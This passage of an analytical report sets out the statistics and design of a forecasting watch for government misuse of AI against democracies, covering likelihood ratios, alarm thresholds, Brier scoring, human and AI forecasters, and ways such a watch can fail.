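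The sample is also very small. The four hits come from two governments, and the two in each country are not independent, because one press operation or one police force produced both. Even if coders searched Poland, Brazil and Spain thoroughly and an indicator never fired, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, because an indicator that fires wrongly in 63% of countries would not fire in any of the three about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). To lower that upper limit to 10%, coders would need 29 countries without an escalation and no false alarm in any of them. V-Dem's lists include enough such countries, but coders would have to read each one's official accounts, tenders and court files in its own languages, including those of governments that never made the news.

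## From indicators to probabilities, alarms and a working watch

Hungary and the seven other countries provide too few hits and misses to show how strong any indicator is. The method for turning readings into a forecast is the same whatever the numbers, so an example with invented numbers can show how a watch would operate and how often it would be wrong.

### Combining indicators

Suppose 10% of the countries under watch escalate each year, so the odds of escalation are 1 to 9. One indicator fires before 75% of escalations and in 20% of years without one, so its likelihood ratio is 75 ÷ 20, or 3.75. When it fires, a forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio to get 3.75 to 9, which is a probability of 3.75 ÷ 12.75, or about 29%.

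A second indicator fires before 60% of escalations and in 20% of quiet years, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two indicators are independent, the odds rise to 11.25 to 9 and the probability of escalation to 56%.

Indicators often won't be independent. AI cartoons on a ministry's account and invented quotes in party ads may come from the same press team, in which case the second sign mostly repeats the first. Suppose that, once the first indicator has fired, the second fires in 90% of the countries that escalate and 75% of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and the probability of escalation is 33%, whereas a forecaster who assumed independence would report 56%. Until there is data on overlap, a cautious monitor would count only one indicator at full strength in each of media, surveillance and law.

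Readings that stay negative also count. The table applies the two independent indicators to a panel of 44 countries, the number V-Dem now lists as declining.

| Which indicators fired | Chance of escalation | Countries a year | Of these, escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| First only | 17% | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Second only | 9% | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 2% | 25.8 | 0.4 |

A monitor who read only the first indicator would raise about 3 true alarms and 8 false ones a year and miss one escalation. When the first indicator fires, the probability of escalation is 29% if nobody has checked the second, but 17% if the monitor has checked it and it has not fired. Reporting only the indicators that fired would therefore inflate forecasts. An indicator that nobody has checked, as with most of the readings in the seven-country comparison, should leave the odds unchanged.

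The base rate of escalation matters as much as the indicators, and nobody has measured it. V-Dem's *The V-Forecast Project* estimates a roughly 4% chance that a country drops a step on V-Dem's regime scale over two years. That is a different event, but if escalation were equally rare, the first indicator alone would raise its probability to only 14%.

### Setting a threshold

A monitor should act when the expected harm from doing nothing exceeds the expected harm from a false alarm. If a miss does six times as much harm as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 6), or about 14%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%.

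The harm of a missed warning is only the damage that a response would have prevented. If a warning would have stopped a quarter of the damage from a forged video, the monitor should count only that quarter. People who have no useful response to escalation should therefore set a high threshold for raising an alarm, even if they think escalation is terrible.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Asking a colleague to spend two days reading tenders does little harm, but cutting off a health ministry's software could hurt patients. A single threshold would be either too high for the first response or too low for the second.

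### Why a few cases cannot fix the ratios

Suppose an indicator fired before three of four escalations and in two of ten quiet years. The likelihood ratio is the same 3.75, but its usual 95% interval runs from about 1 to about 15. With a base rate of 10%, the probability of escalation after the indicator fires could be anywhere from 10% to 62%. Ten times as many cases with the same proportions would narrow that range to between 21% and 39%. Collecting those 40 escalations from a panel of 44 countries would take about nine years.

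The ratios may also differ between kinds of country. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg compared the 2013 scores of countries that Freedom House later downgraded with those of countries that held steady. Among "Free" countries, low economic opportunity was the strongest sign of a later downgrade. Among "Partly Free" countries, a weak civil society was a sign, but poor election scores were not. These are correlations from one period and concern democracy in general, but they give reason to doubt that one ratio for "an AI video on an official account" will suit both Slovenia and Togo.

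Until the estimates improve, a monitor should start with ratios closer to 1 than the early evidence suggests and publish a range with every probability, because "between 15% and 40%" reflects current knowledge better than "29%".

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the standard way to grade probability forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

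Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.21. Reporting 10% to avoid offending a government worsens the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 60% to attract attention worsens it to 0.30.

A Brier score of 0.25 is far too easy a target for rare events. With a base rate of 10%, someone who forecasts 10% for every country every year scores 0.09. A forecaster who used the first indicator perfectly would score 0.077, an improvement small enough that chance could easily hide it. A monitor would need roughly 200 country-years, or nearly five years of the 44-country panel, before the expected gap between the two scores was as large as its 95% margin of error.

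*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts, illustrates how much luck matters. It reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the firm's forecasters on 16 races and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. Those figures assumed that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one race could shift the firm's score by more than the reported gap between the firm and the market.

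It helps to split the score into three parts, a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces to Murphy (1973). Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the event happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky countries from safe ones. Analysts can correct poor reliability by adjusting the probabilities, but they need better indicators if the forecasts have no resolution.

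### Formulas, experts, tournaments and AI forecasters

A fixed formula is the most transparent way to produce the probabilities because anyone can rerun it. V-Dem's forecast took the plain average of three machine-learning models, which drew on more than 400 variables. Such models need many past cases to learn from, and there are almost none for AI misuse. They also need upkeep, and V-Dem's public *V-Forecast* page shows risk estimates for 2022 and 2023.

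Formulas can also hide judgements. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025 2026 Technical Report* (2025) forecasts election violence up to two years ahead and gives each country a single score, the probability of severe violence plus half the probability of limited violence. A country with a 20% chance of severe violence therefore gets the same score as one with a 40% chance of limited violence, though the two need different preparations. A watch should give separate probabilities for each level of misuse.

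Expert panels know things that formulas leave out, but they tend to overestimate the chance of bad events. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares political scientists' predictions about 69 possible bad events in American politics with what happened. On average, they gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% happened. Individual predictions had a mean squared error (Brier score) of 0.20. Predicting 22% for every event would have given a better score of 0.17, though forecasters could not have known that rate in advance.

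Taking the median of all the experts' forecasts lowered the error to 0.17, and correcting that median for past pessimism lowered it to 0.10. The correction appears to be based on the same 69 events that Little scored, so it will probably work less well on new ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%, so the panel was much better at ranking risks than at estimating their probabilities.

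Country specialists are not clearly better forecasters than good generalists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 169 people and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, found that specialists were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The questions were about topics such as AI, climate and pandemics, so the result may not apply to a government whose language few forecasters read.

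Tournaments let anyone forecast and reward the most accurate forecasters. The closest example to this subject is the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which has 39 questions about specific acts, such as opening formal investigations of universities. According to the announcement, the organisers filled in data for 2021 to 2024 so that forecasters had base rates. A watch on AI misuse should also give forecasters data from earlier years.

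Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that by August, 11 of the 37 events the index still tracked for 2025 and 2026 had happened, including the five that forecasters had thought most likely. But the crowd gave only a 7% chance to a senior military leader joining an election campaign when one had already filed to run for Congress. It gave 13% to a large contract for a donor to the president's cause when that contract already existed. Both events were public, and the crowd had missed them. These were American-politics enthusiasts forecasting events in the United States, so a crowd will miss many more in Cambodia.

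Larger samples are more encouraging. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that the best models of the time beat the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but were well behind expert forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used human forecasts from 2024.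 Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the limitation.

Live contests avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

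An AI forecaster can read the news in dozens of languages every night, which volunteer forecasters will not do for a country like Togo. In the American index, two AI systems found the military candidacy that the crowd had missed, and one of them cited the contract that led Metaculus to settle the other question. But the AI systems also stretched definitions. One put the chance of a state losing its law against lawsuits meant to intimidate at 98%, while the crowd put it at 3%, and Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence met the criteria. The crowd's and the AI systems' forecasts were closely correlated for 2027 and 2028 (0.88) but only weakly for 2025 and 2026 (0.30), when some of the evidence was already in. Much of their disagreement was about what counted as an event.

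A monitor should therefore let AI systems search for evidence and propose a probability, and leave people to decide whether an act meets the definition. It can grade the systems only on questions that open after they were built. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, cautions against tests on questions that have already resolved because information about the outcome often leaks in. For example, an AI system that appears to predict Fidesz's pension video today may have read about it.

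Running all four side by side is probably best. The formula gives a starting number that anyone can check, and the experts, the crowd and the AI systems each submit an adjusted number before seeing the others'. After a few years, the scores will show whose adjustments improved on the formula.

### Running the watch

The panel would consist of V-Dem's 44 declining countries and 30 others drawn at random from those that are not declining. The second group would help measure false alarms. Countries should stay on the panel for at least five years, because dropping those where misuse does not escalate would make the indicators look better than they are.

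Each month, coders would take readings for the 17 public indicators proposed earlier. Covering 74 countries would require 1,258 readings, or 2,516 with two independent coders. At ten minutes each, those 2,516 readings would take about 420 hours a month, the work of roughly three people, plus part-time staff who read each country's languages. It would be sensible to start with only the indicators on official accounts, invented words for opponents, tenders and new laws, because these need only material that governments and parties publish themselves.

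Monthly readings also mean that forecasts have to be updated as the period they cover runs out. A 29% chance over twelve months is about 3% a month if the risk is spread evenly, so after nine months without the event, only about 8% remains for the last three. Leaving the figure at 29% all year would mislead readers by the autumn.

Definitions should be published before the first reading and frozen for a year at a time, and any change should start a new series. Even careful organisers get definitions wrong. Metaculus annulled a question about large mergers because the wording misstated what two American agencies do and depended on non-public information. It also mistakenly settled a question about troop deployments as "yes", then annulled and relaunched it. Such mistakes do little damage if everyone can see them, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) keeps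 annulled questions on display so that the record is complete.

Existing incident databases can provide leads and help catch cases the coders miss. They include the OECD's automated list, the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of all kinds of harm from AI, and the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. None can show a trend by itself, since a rise in entries may only mean more reporting.

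Comparing two lists can give a rough idea of how many cases both have missed. Suppose the coders find 30 political deepfakes in a region, a database lists 20, and 12 are on both lists. The coders caught 12 of the database's 20, or 60%. If they caught 60% of all political deepfakes in the region, the true total is about 50, of which the two lists together hold 38. The estimate will be too low if both lists rely on the same newspapers, which is likely, and it doesn't account for deepfakes that no newspaper could find.

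AI companies would add monthly counts for the four indicators that only they can see. Since outsiders can't check these counts, the monitor should publish each forecast with and without them. A company's first year of counts should only set a baseline, because otherwise its decision to start reporting would look like a sudden rise in misuse.

A new organisation may be unnecessary, because existing fact-checkers, digital rights groups and universities already collect much of the raw material. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, describe work in this field as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique", but a small central team could maintain the definitions, the panel and the scores.

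### What each alarm should trigger

The thresholds below follow from the cost rule, using invented costs.

| Chance of escalation | Harm of a miss, if a false alarm counts as 1 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 14% or more | 6 | Closer review: a fresh coder, a search of tenders and court files, written questions to the government |
| 50% or more | 1 | Private warning to fact-checkers, election officials and AI companies, which re-examine government-linked accounts |
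| 75% or more | One third | Limits on sales: companies decline new contracts for the risky use by the agency concerned, and review the decision after six months |

In the example, about 11 countries a year would get a closer review. Most would turn out not to be escalating, so the review should stay private at first. Three or four would reach the second level, and about half of those warnings would be right.

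The threshold for limiting sales is deliberately high. Three independent signs with likelihood ratios of 3.75, 3 and 3 would give a probability of 79%, but none of the country cases so far had three independent signs before an escalation. Even then, a government should not lose a contract because of a forecast alone. Companies should also require one documented act of misuse by the same agency, and should limit only the use in question. If a police force searched protesters' posts, its software for translating emergency calls should keep working. A documented act at level 3 would justify the same limits without any forecast.

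### How a watch can fail

Governments may avoid whatever the monitor measures. A ministry can reword its copied posts or buy a general office assistant instead of a surveillance tool. Atkinson and O'Bryan name such countermeasures as a risk of their method. The best response is to include indicators that are hard to avoid. For example, a government usually needs a law for its use of face recognition at rallies to stand up in court, and laws are public. A monitor can also keep a few indicators sealed for a year by publishing a digital fingerprint of each definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Publishing the definitions at the end of the year then shows that nobody wrote them after the fact. Sealed indicators can't support a public warning until then, so most indicators should be public. Some avoidance is welcome, such as when a party stops forging videos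 in order to stay off a list.

The arithmetic makes some false accusations certain. The monitor can limit the damage by giving a probability and its range instead of a verdict, and by printing the government's reply beside it. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend that public reports emphasise uncertainty, overall trends and corroboration over confident claims about single documents. The monitor should also publish every alarm after its window closes, including the false ones. This would embarrass it about eight times a year, but listing only the successes would mislead readers.

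Governments on the list will call the monitor partisan, and sometimes they will have a point. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises this problem for the American index, where one group chooses the questions and readers may doubt that it is nonpartisan. Letting critics from the governing side propose indicators and scoring forecasts separately for left-wing and right-wing governments would be a stronger answer than promising neutrality. If the monitor gave both groups an average of 30%, and 29% of one group escalated but only 12% of the other, the scores would show that it had overstated the risk for the second group. This check needs years of data, and until then the best evidence of fairness is the random choice of comparison countries and the use of identical tests for every country.

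Funding can disappear suddenly, as it did when the American aid freeze forced Freedom House to cut programmes. No single funder should pay for more than about a quarter of the work, and governments on the panel should pay for none of it. AI companies are also awkward funders, since the watch grades their customers. The cheapest protection against a loss of funding is to publish the code, the codebook and all past readings, so that another group could restart the series within weeks.

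Retaliation is harder to address. The monitor can store its data abroad and keep local coders anonymous, as V-Dem does with its experts, but a police force with good surveillance tools may still identify them. Local groups should be able to withdraw at any time, and the monitor should mark a country unscorable if it has no safe coders there. A company's best protection is to publish the same limits for every government in advance, so that when it refuses one customer it is applying a rule. The Pentagon punished Anthropic even though its two limits were in its contract terms, so a published rule gives a company a stronger case in court but little other protection. A limit shared by several companies would be more robust, because a government could not get around it just by switching suppliers.

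Some alarms will go unanswered. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, explain why defenders of democracy often fail to act together. In Türkiye's 2010 referendum, the government put 26 constitutional amendments into one package. Most were popular reforms, but several opened the way to packing the courts. Many democrats judged the amendments one by one and voted yes, while others saw a pattern and were treated as alarmists. A watch could help by measuring the pattern before the argument starts. But warnings about democracy from opposition parties also look self-interested, which is one more reason for the monitor to stay out of campaigns.

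Alarms can also discourage the people they are meant to help. After the Venezuelan opposition denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent, it struggled to get its own voters to the polls, and it boycotted the 2005 legislative elections. Somer and McCoy contrast this with Turkish opposition politicians, who publicly insist that elections are winnable. Warnings should therefore describe what a government may do with AI without suggesting that the vote is already lost, a suggestion that would have been wrong in Hungary.

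The best way to prevent unanswered alarms is to have each recipient agree in writing beforehand what it will do at each alarm level, who will do it and within how many days. The monitor should publish how often recipients do what they agreed. If an election office ignores three warnings in a row, the monitor should publicly ask why or remove it from the list of recipients.

If a warning leads an AI company to close the accounts and the forged video never appears, the warning will be recorded as a false alarm. The monitor should therefore log every response and ask forecasters for both the chance of escalation if nobody acts and the chance if somebody does. Forecasters are not yet good at such conditional questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the open problems for AI forecasters, and Bright Line Watch found that one AI system explicitly ignored the condition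 it was given, and suspected some human experts of doing the same. Until forecasters improve, a monitor should report alarms that drew a response separately from those that did not, and measure false alarms only in the second group.
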